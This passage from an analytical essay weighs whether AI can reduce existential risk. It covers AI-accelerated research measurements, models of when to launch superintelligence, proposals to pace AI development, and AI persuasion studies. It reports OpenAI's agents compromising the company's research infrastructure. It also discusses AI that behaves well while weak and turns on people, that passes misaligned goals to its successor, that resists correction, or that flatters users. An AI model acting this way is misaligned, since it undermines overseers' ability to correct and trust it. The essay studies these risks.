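AI could, however, lower the cost. If it fell to $100 billion, the same country would come out $50 billion ahead even if no other country paid. It might still wait in the hope that another country would go first. AI inspectors could also make it easier to share the cost, but they would do little about a government that would rather benefit while others pay.

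Thorstad also warns that protective technology can be dangerous. We can prepare for an asteroid by storing food, but full protection requires a way to push large asteroids off course. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that leading pessimists, including Ord, think developing this technology would be a bad idea, because mining companies and armies would probably use it, creating more danger than it removed. Ord estimates that natural risks are so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit.

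An AI that designed a perfect deflector would not reduce this problem, because the difficulty is who controls the device. The same is true of AI police and some biological research, but not of things such as air filters and grain stores, which nobody can use to destroy a city.

### What climate change shows about knowledge and action

Climate change tests whether knowledge is enough. Nielsen recounts that scientists disagreed about it in the early twentieth century, built satisfactory models from the 1950s and 1960s, and reached today's consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments set a limit of 1.5 degrees of warming only in 2015. In a scenario imagined in a Jamaica Gleaner commentary (2026), people invest $15 trillion and in 2035 create a mind that seems able to solve any problem. The world is due to pass the 1.5-degree limit at around the same time. Such a mind could tell us to burn less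 coal, oil and gas, but we have known to do that for decades.

Part of the difficulty in dealing with climate change was that clean energy cost more than coal, so the case supports the view that will is what is missing less clearly than it first appears. In the 2010s solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper, and many people now buy them just to save money. Ord judged in 2024 that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Better and cheaper machines contributed a great deal to this, and much more than better diagnosis did. *The world needs more intelligence* (2024) argues that intelligence has always been expensive, and that making it cheap would help with problems such as climate change. This is quite plausible when the help needed is the invention of cheaper equipment.

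This case gives more reason to doubt AI's value as an adviser than as an inventor. It also gives reason to doubt that inventions would help soon enough. The improvement took decades, and the world still has to build the solar farms and power lines. That pace may be acceptable when the danger is gradual warming, but it would be too slow against a new pathogen.

### How to tell who is right

The critics expect different things to happen, and people could check some of their predictions within a few years.

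| Critic | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Small groups become much more dangerous even if the leading AI systems stay obedient | Very capable AI spreads widely for many years and small groups do no more harm |
| Dickens | AI makes deadly pathogens easier to create before it makes pandemics easy to stop | Detection, vaccines and clean air improve first |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI that behaved well while weak turns on people once it can win | Researchers learn to predict how a much stronger AI will behave, and stronger systems bear them out |
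| Narayanan and Kapoor | Hospitals, factories and governments take decades to change, however good AI becomes | They hand critical work to AI within a few years, and it goes well |
| Thorstad | Countries neglect defences that would benefit the whole world | Countries pay for them promptly, without a disaster to prompt them |

A few years without a disaster would be limited evidence that advanced AI is safe, because Nielsen expects things to go well at first, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to wait before acting. Thorstad's prediction is much easier to test. If AI makes air filters cheap enough for every school and governments still don't install them, a lack of intelligence was not the obstacle.

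## How AI becomes capable, and how much time that leaves

Whether AI can help in time depends on how it becomes capable. An AI that could design a vaccine against anything would be little help if it arrived a year after an engineered virus, or so suddenly that nobody had grounds to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and governments to take decades to adopt AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that gives people no time to correct a mistake. They disagree about speed as much as about what AI can do.

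### A sudden jump or a gradual loop

People use "recursive self-improvement" to describe two different processes. In the older picture, which Ord associates with Yudkowsky, a single program rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer, and rewrites itself again. It reaches superintelligence before anyone can step in, so its makers have to get its goals right beforehand. At AI companies now, thousands of researchers and many AI systems work together on the next models. AI takes over coding and simple experiments first, and perhaps more of the research later.

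The gradual loop leaves time for testing and repair. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. A company can do this while the misbehaving system is too weak to resist. Ord points out that people first encountered weak versions of cars and guns, and learned from harm they could survive. A sudden jump in AI capability could skip the weak versions that make this learning possible.

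Institutions also need time to adopt AI. Ord thinks that even a new superintelligence might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks experience, relationships and other people's trust. He guesses it would need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. If AI improves gradually, it can gain much of that experience along the way, but after a sudden jump it might have to start learning the job when the danger is already here.

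The route also affects who has access. While progress is steady, a company one year behind stays one year behind. But if the leader alone starts to move ten times faster, a year later it is ten years ahead, measured at the old pace. Narrow access keeps dangerous tools away from terrorists, but it also keeps them from the people who would build defences, and it gives the owner enormous power. Access is already uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration shows up only if one counts them. Governments that watch only public models may therefore learn too late how little time they have.

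A gradual loop can still be a fast one, and there is now some evidence of how fast.

### What METR and OpenAI measured

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which evaluates advanced AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

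The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it.

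Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up its competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word for it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have shown whether Carlsmith's safety loop was getting enough resources to keep up.

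Developers can also misjudge how far their AI has advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Better tests might not solve this, because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

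Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the total from two units to four requires methods to contribute three.

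Finding better methods takes human work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling progress through work alone takes nine times as much work. After allowing for uncertainty, and for improvements becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff there informally estimate about twelve times.

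Those figures may be too high. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa, giving a personal opinion, has modelled what happens when AI speeds up coding but other work holds researchers back. In the simplest case, if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and more code requires proportionally more of that work, even instant coding can only double their output. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over nine-tenths of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is far below nine-tenths, though AI can also speed up work that it doesn't lead.

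OpenAI measured how often its agents finish a task without help. Its second *Research acceleration* (2026) report appeared in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

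The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varies widely with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the complex code that serves models to users.

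### Whether the loop would explode

A gradual loop could accelerate until it looked much like the sudden jump. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether progress accelerates once AI does AI research depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's performance takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings fit into four years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

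*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses past gains in software to estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that any such loop must eventually level off, but think the limits are very far away. By some measures, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

Ord argued in July 2026 that the loop probably wouldn't cause an explosion, though he found the possibility credible. He thought coding might not be what limits AI research, which also involves deciding which experiments to run, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new designs. In his view, AI had yet to show that it could do these things. Even if AI could replace every human researcher, progress might level off as the problems became harder. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and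 that at least doubles the pace of science, was 2038. His 80 per cent interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred, and he couldn't rule out such AI arriving in nine months.

Some of the evidence published since then fits his view. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents did. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

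Other evidence suggests that this is changing. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement, and said that people had come up with the ideas behind a model called GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But according to The Rundown AI, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are the views of some people at one company, but they concern the ability that Ord's argument depends on AI lacking. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten years before Ord's median date for a more demanding milestone.

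Ord doesn't think a loop that fizzles out would be safe either. Like Carlsmith, he worries that safety work would fall behind capabilities work. He adds that a misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its own goals. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to complete the loop safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down.

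### Which abilities come first

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times while a program checks the answers, and training then reinforces whatever worked. Tests can check code in the same way. Ord contrasts this with learning to run a café, where an AI using the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

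Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the complex code for serving models, which engineers can test. But it suggests AI will be a good inventor before it is a good policy adviser. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. A mistaken assumption in an arms treaty, by contrast, might go unnoticed for ten years, until a war exposes it. Each treaty also differs from the last, and people disagree about which ones succeeded, so AI has little to train on.

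Ord's worry about systems that produce answers to please the user applies here too. He compares such answers to persuasive essays. He suspects that as models get better at avoiding mistakes users can detect, their answers may be becoming vaguer rather than more accurate. A minister who asked such a system about a rival's intentions could easily mistake a fluent answer for an insightful one.

There is some reason to expect better. AI can practise forecasting next month's events because those forecasts can be checked within weeks, although this may not help much with disasters that have never happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI could not surpass people in work that depends on intuition and creativity. They also suggest that simulations could replace some experiments, even in the social sciences. If the OpenAI researchers are right about Codex, AI has already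 begun to help judge which research ideas are promising. However, research ideas get tested within weeks, so judging them is much more like coding than diplomacy.

The same order applies to attacks. A computer can check immediately whether a program has broken into another machine, so AI can practise hacking as readily as it practises proofs. Testing a new biological virus takes a laboratory and time, because the virus has to work in living things. If good judgement comes last, AI will at first widen the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom that worried Sagan.

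### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in under ten years, starting once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as much AI work each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI research effort equalled human effort, it would soon be many times larger.

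They calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs at least 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. This estimate allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, reaching almost ten million times its starting level after ten years. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the requirement to 10,000 times, that effort would be nearly a thousand times what is needed.

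The argument is weakest on how far thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace matters, not that of the slowest field, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computing and simulation even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be right about technology as a whole, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes AI will end the period of peril. A century of progress in software would not protect people from a pandemic if vaccines still had to go through trials at the usual speed.

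The 31-hour Cuban Missile Crisis comes from a larger thought experiment that squeezes the years 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People themselves don't speed up, so it is as if everyone had lived through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Dangers and protections would both arrive sooner because they come from much of the same science. Cheaper gene synthesis helps people make both vaccines and biological weapons. Better robots could build protective equipment or insect-sized armed drones. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the annual risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. They want people to use the same progress to install germ-killing ultraviolet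 lamps, stockpile protective gear and track new pathogens.

If everything sped up equally, these things would happen in the same order as before, only sooner. The order changes when research speeds up and other work does not. Suppose that a defence takes ten years to invent and five years to install, and that the weapon it guards against takes 20 years to invent:

| Pace | Defence in place | Weapon exists | Result |
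|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Year 15 | Year 20 | Five years to spare |
| Research ten times faster | Year 6 | Year 2 | Four years without protection |
| Research and installation ten times faster | Year 1.5 | Year 2 | Six months to spare |

Speed does help with state risks, such as nuclear war by miscalculation, because people would spend fewer years exposed to them before better protections arrived.

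## Whether to build sooner or wait

Waiting for safer AI prolongs exposure to every other danger, but launching early increases the risk from the AI itself. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best time to launch. Their answers range from "at once" to "never", mostly because they use different numbers and differ on which people to count.

### When another year stops helping

The simplest model is Binder's (2021), which Bostrom (2026) describes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as trading background state risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. In the model, something other than AI has a constant chance, d, of destroying humanity each year. People can launch a superintelligence at any time. The launch causes extinction with probability R, and otherwise the AI is aligned and removes every other danger. Safety research lowers R at a rate k.

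Suppose humanity waits one more year. Its chance of surviving shrinks by a fraction d, because something else may strike first. But the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − R, grows by about kR, a proportional gain of kR/(1 − R). Waiting makes sense as long as that gain is larger than d, so the best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

kR/(1 − R) = d, which gives R = d/(d + k)

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, humanity should launch a superintelligence when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If safety work cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less. The wait can still be longer, since the risk falls so slowly. The table starts from Ord's guess of a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would end in disaster.

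| Background risk per year | Launch point if AI risk falls 10% a year | Launch point if AI risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Ord's estimates without AI) | 0.7%, after 34 years | 6.5%, after 112 years |
| 0.1% | 1%, after 30 years | 9%, after 79 years |
| 0.7% (an even chance of disaster per century) | 6.5%, after 11 years | Launch at once |

In the middle row, launching today gives humanity an 80 per cent chance. Waiting 30 years raises it to 96 per cent if safety research goes well, but waiting 79 years raises it only to 84 per cent if research is slow.

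The model assumes that aligned AI would remove all other risks. If it removed only half of them, a year's delay would add half as much risk, and the 1 per cent threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent.

It also assumes that whoever decides cares about all of humanity. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would launch an AI when the risk was 9 per cent, rather than wait for it to fall to 1 per cent. A safety advance can therefore leave humanity worse off. Suppose an AI carries a 12 per cent risk and nobody dares to use it, and then researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8 per cent. The government now launches, exposing everyone to an 8 per cent risk when humanity would have done better to wait.

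In a rougher comparison, McAleese (2022) guesses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. On these guesses, each year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add about 0.003 points a year on Ord's estimates, or roughly 300 times less, so humanity could wait for centuries if those were the only other dangers.

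New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers total about 8 per cent this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these dangers are larger than AI's or growing. But on McAleese's own numbers, the case for delay is stronger than that. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the one point by which McAleese guesses a year of alignment research would lower AI risk. Building sooner would be safer only if the other dangers arrived close together or alignment research went much more slowly. McAleese says the one-point guess only has to be within a factor of ten of the truth, but if it were ten times too high, the gap would almost disappear.

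Long delays could also make AI itself more dangerous. Computers would keep getting cheaper, and McAleese warns that small teams with no safety staff could eventually afford a superintelligence.

### Counting only people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when superintelligence should arrive if we care only about people who already exist. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

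His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97.1 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

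Bostrom's next model allows waiting, instead of offering only a choice between now and never. It has the same structure as Binder's, but the harm from waiting is that individuals die. To match a remaining life of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, 25 times the background risk of 0.1 per cent used above. With 2.5 per cent in Binder's formula and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. (Bostrom's fuller formula gives 19 per cent.) Replacing the background risk with individuals' risk of death accounts for most of the difference between the cautious answer and the hasty one.

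The next table gives some of the waiting times he finds best. The figures in brackets use a 3 per cent discount rate, so each year of life counts for less the further off it is.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) |
| 50% | None (29 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
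| 80% | 14 years (76 years) | 14 years (16 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Discounting future years favours waiting, because it removes most of the value of the centuries after a successful launch but barely discounts the risk of dying next year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching sooner looks better again, and the 29-year wait drops to zero.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people die each year. The 2.5 per cent figure is right only as an average over whole lifetimes, because most people alive now are young and will die decades from now. The lower figure applies to a wait of a year or two. Using it lowers the acceptable risk from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

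### Fast, then slow

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to jump, rather than stay constant, once researchers have a finished system that they can probe and use for safety work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A risk that starts at 20 per cent drops to about 10 per cent in the first 16 months but only to 8 per cent over the following five years, so the best pause is about 16 months. If the risk starts at 80 per cent or more, the best pause is a little over six years.

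Bostrom summarises his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully. In his model, if this technology were five years away and the starting risk were 20 per cent, the best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months.

That advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary engineering faults, but much less so for a system that behaves well because people are studying it, which is the case MIRI worries about. Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of the model, but the AI doesn't try to pass them, so a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails 30 per cent of the time. Even with an AI that doesn't try to pass, testing lowers the average risk at launch in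 the scenario above only from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent.

### Whom the calculation leaves out

Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work that, he says, "might never get done". This omission matters more than any number in his tables. If only existing people count, a 50% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of half of them. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction will think the 50% chance that everyone dies is far worse.

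The restriction infuriated the mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls it "a kind of deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!* because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as the result of his assumptions, although he chose which assumptions to publish first. Häggström also objects that many existing people want humanity to continue, as well as wanting long and pleasant lives for themselves. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble, and he points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. No survey supports that guess, but his demand for consent doesn't need one.

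Readers made similar complaints in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Another said that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as a whole, but that it deserves study because it may be part of a more plausible view. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait better for people alive today. Such progress would be a much safer way to extend their lives than hurrying a superintelligence.

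Bostrom also says that the paper doesn't support any particular policy, though its wording is sometimes bolder than that. One version says it "becomes clear" that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The version on the forum says only that this "becomes plausible", which is as much as the models support.

### Why faster progress might lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner look at technology in general and whether civilisation survives in the long run. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity must pass through a 100-year stage with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving that stage is about 82 per cent. If it develops twice as fast, the stage lasts only 50 years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The total risk falls, though people living at the time might see the danger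 grow more quickly and conclude that progress was endangering them.

In this model, moving faster does no harm even if technology never becomes safe, because extinction is then certain at any pace. Stopping is the only policy with no chance of long-term survival, since a constant hazard eventually destroys everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

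The result holds only if everything speeds up together. The paper gives a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor, which shrinks over time as policies and protective tools improve. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If technology speeds up enough while the protections improve no faster than before, that chance falls to zero. AI could easily cause this by accelerating research without accelerating the institutions that must respond to it.

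### Risk that rises and then falls with wealth

This first model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Aschenbrenner offered one in 2020. He argued that humanity can already build technologies that could end it, but is still too poor to be willing to pay for much protection. Growth would first raise the risk and then lower it, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

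In the version he wrote with Trammell, a planner divides what society produces between consumption and safety. A poor society badly needs consumption, so the planner accepts risky technologies as they arrive. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption to reduce the danger.

Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

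They illustrate the curve with γ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of lasting. They picked some inputs to make the graph clear, so the 65 per cent isn't a forecast. In this example, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap also raised the risk from deploying superintelligence by about one percentage point, that would cancel the gain.

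Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's original model. That fits climate change, but pessimists mainly fear engineered viruses and AI, which can become more dangerous however little people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem, and it probably does, because technology itself raises the hazard in that model.

Thorstad also argues that countries may leave the cost to others and that people can misuse protections. These objections are harder to answer, because the planner in the model acts for the whole world and its spending always reduces the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Such a failure may be more likely than they think, given how governments have prepared for pandemics.

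### When the step itself is the danger

The calculation changes again if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose a step takes ten years and carries a risk of 1 per cent a year, about 10 per cent in all. If people take it in five years instead and the yearly risk doubles, the total stays at about 10 per cent, just as pulling the trigger faster in Russian roulette doesn't change the number of pulls. If the yearly risk quadruples, the total rises to almost 20 per cent. If it less than doubles, the total falls.

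Good policy can make building sooner the better choice, because some protections cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works however many laboratories are active. Safety equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own.

Rushing to build superintelligence seems unwise. If people build it in half the time, they have half as long to learn how to align it, so the yearly risk could well more than double. The main hope of avoiding this is that AI will do much of the safety research, as Carlsmith proposes.

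All of this is consistent with the case for faster growth in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures against particular dangers, provided that they slow general progress only slightly. Delaying one dangerous kind of AI might once have met that condition easily. The condition will be harder to meet if AI does most of the world's research, because delaying AI would then also delay vaccines and clean energy.

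### What abundance is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious answer than Bostrom. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they model how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the explosive growth that AI could bring by fully automating work. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero.

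The reason is again that each increase in wealth improves life less than the last. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, unlimited consumption would make life only about 50 per cent better than it is now. To get unlimited wealth instead of today's standard of living for ever, a planner would accept at most a one in three chance of extinction, and a much smaller chance if slower growth would eventually bring most of the wealth anyway. Growiec and Prettner reach a different answer only when they assume that well-being can rise without limit.

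Bostrom's planner accepts far more risk because AI gives people 35 times as many years of life, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra possessions. He notes that the economist Charles Jones found something similar in 2024, with the risk worth taking rising greatly if AI also reduces deaths. The economists' case for caution is therefore stronger for an AI that mainly makes us rich than for one that would extend our lives.

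Growiec and Prettner consider a risk that the timing models omit. An AI might start out with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, leading to disaster years after a successful launch. They calculate the total risk from four probabilities: that advanced AI arrives, that it takes over major decisions, that it is misaligned from the start, and that, if it isn't, it later proves impossible to correct. With each at 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. A third of that comes from the delayed failures, which a pause for testing before launch might not reveal.

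### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

People inside the industry now want a way to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

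A 90-day wait does well in most of these models. About 15 million people die from all causes in that time. If the AI carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year, the wait removes about half a percentage point of risk, equivalent to saving some 40 million lives. That makes the wait worthwhile even if only existing people count. If the AI's risk were 5 per cent, the wait would save the equivalent of about 10 million lives, fewer than the number who die during it. It would then not be worthwhile if only existing people count, but it would still be well worth it for anyone who cares about humanity's future.

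For those who want a ban, 90 days is far too short. MIRI's leaders believe the risk is at least 90 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, a 90-day wait would only reduce it to about 88 per cent.

The arithmetic also holds only if developers use the time for safety. A company could obey the rule and spend the 90 days preparing its next training run. Competition also makes waiting harder. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a single 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. A law solves this problem among American companies but doesn't bind Chinese ones, which is presumably why the July letter calls for an international effort.

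Opponents distrust the motives behind the plan. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is natural when the head of a leading company proposes the rules, though it doesn't show that the rules are bad. But slowing down without a law carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

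Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse the next one. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends. A brief moratorium could become permanent. Most of these problems apply more to a long general pause than to a wait of a few months between models, but repeated short waits could cause some of them too.

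### The numbers that decide it

The first unknown is the risk of launching today. Ord puts it at 20 per cent, McAleese put it at 50 for 2022, and MIRI puts it above 90. All three figures are judgements, and none is based on a record of past launches.

Estimates of the background risk are hardly firmer. Ord's estimates imply about 0.07 per cent a year, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 0.1 per cent from Nicholas Stern's work on the economics of climate change. Alexander's view of a world without AI implies a figure several times higher, although he includes social decline. The background risk could also rise during a pause, because people would keep using existing AI, some of them to design weapons. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the best wait in his example falls from 16 months to less than seven.

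The choice of whom to count can change the acceptable risk from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. More research on AI won't settle that choice, because it isn't an empirical matter.

The rate at which safety work reduces the danger is the least known of all, and Bostrom tries values from zero to 99 per cent a year. METR could estimate how quickly Anthropic's models are improving because it had tests of what they can do, but nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly the risk of catastrophe is falling, and it may not be falling. The UK AI Security Institute has found that the most advanced models are getting harder to monitor, which suggests that in at least one respect the problem is growing faster than safety research is advancing.

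## Whether AI can change what people and governments choose

Even a perfect plan for preventing a war works only if governments act on it. The timing models assume that an aligned superintelligence would remove the other dangers soon after its launch. It might deal with asteroids by inventing something, but to prevent wars, arms races and careless laboratory work, it would have to change what people choose or take the choice away from them.

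An AI can influence a choice in four ways without making the choice itself. It can advise people who ask, persuade people who may not have asked, mediate between opponents, or check that the parties to an agreement keep it. The largest experiments are on persuasion, and nearly all of them involve members of the public with little at stake.

### Changing people's minds

Psychologists have often treated belief in conspiracy theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes discussing it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The rest discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The debunking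 conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers think earlier attempts failed because they offered everyone the same rebuttal, whereas the model could answer each person's evidence.

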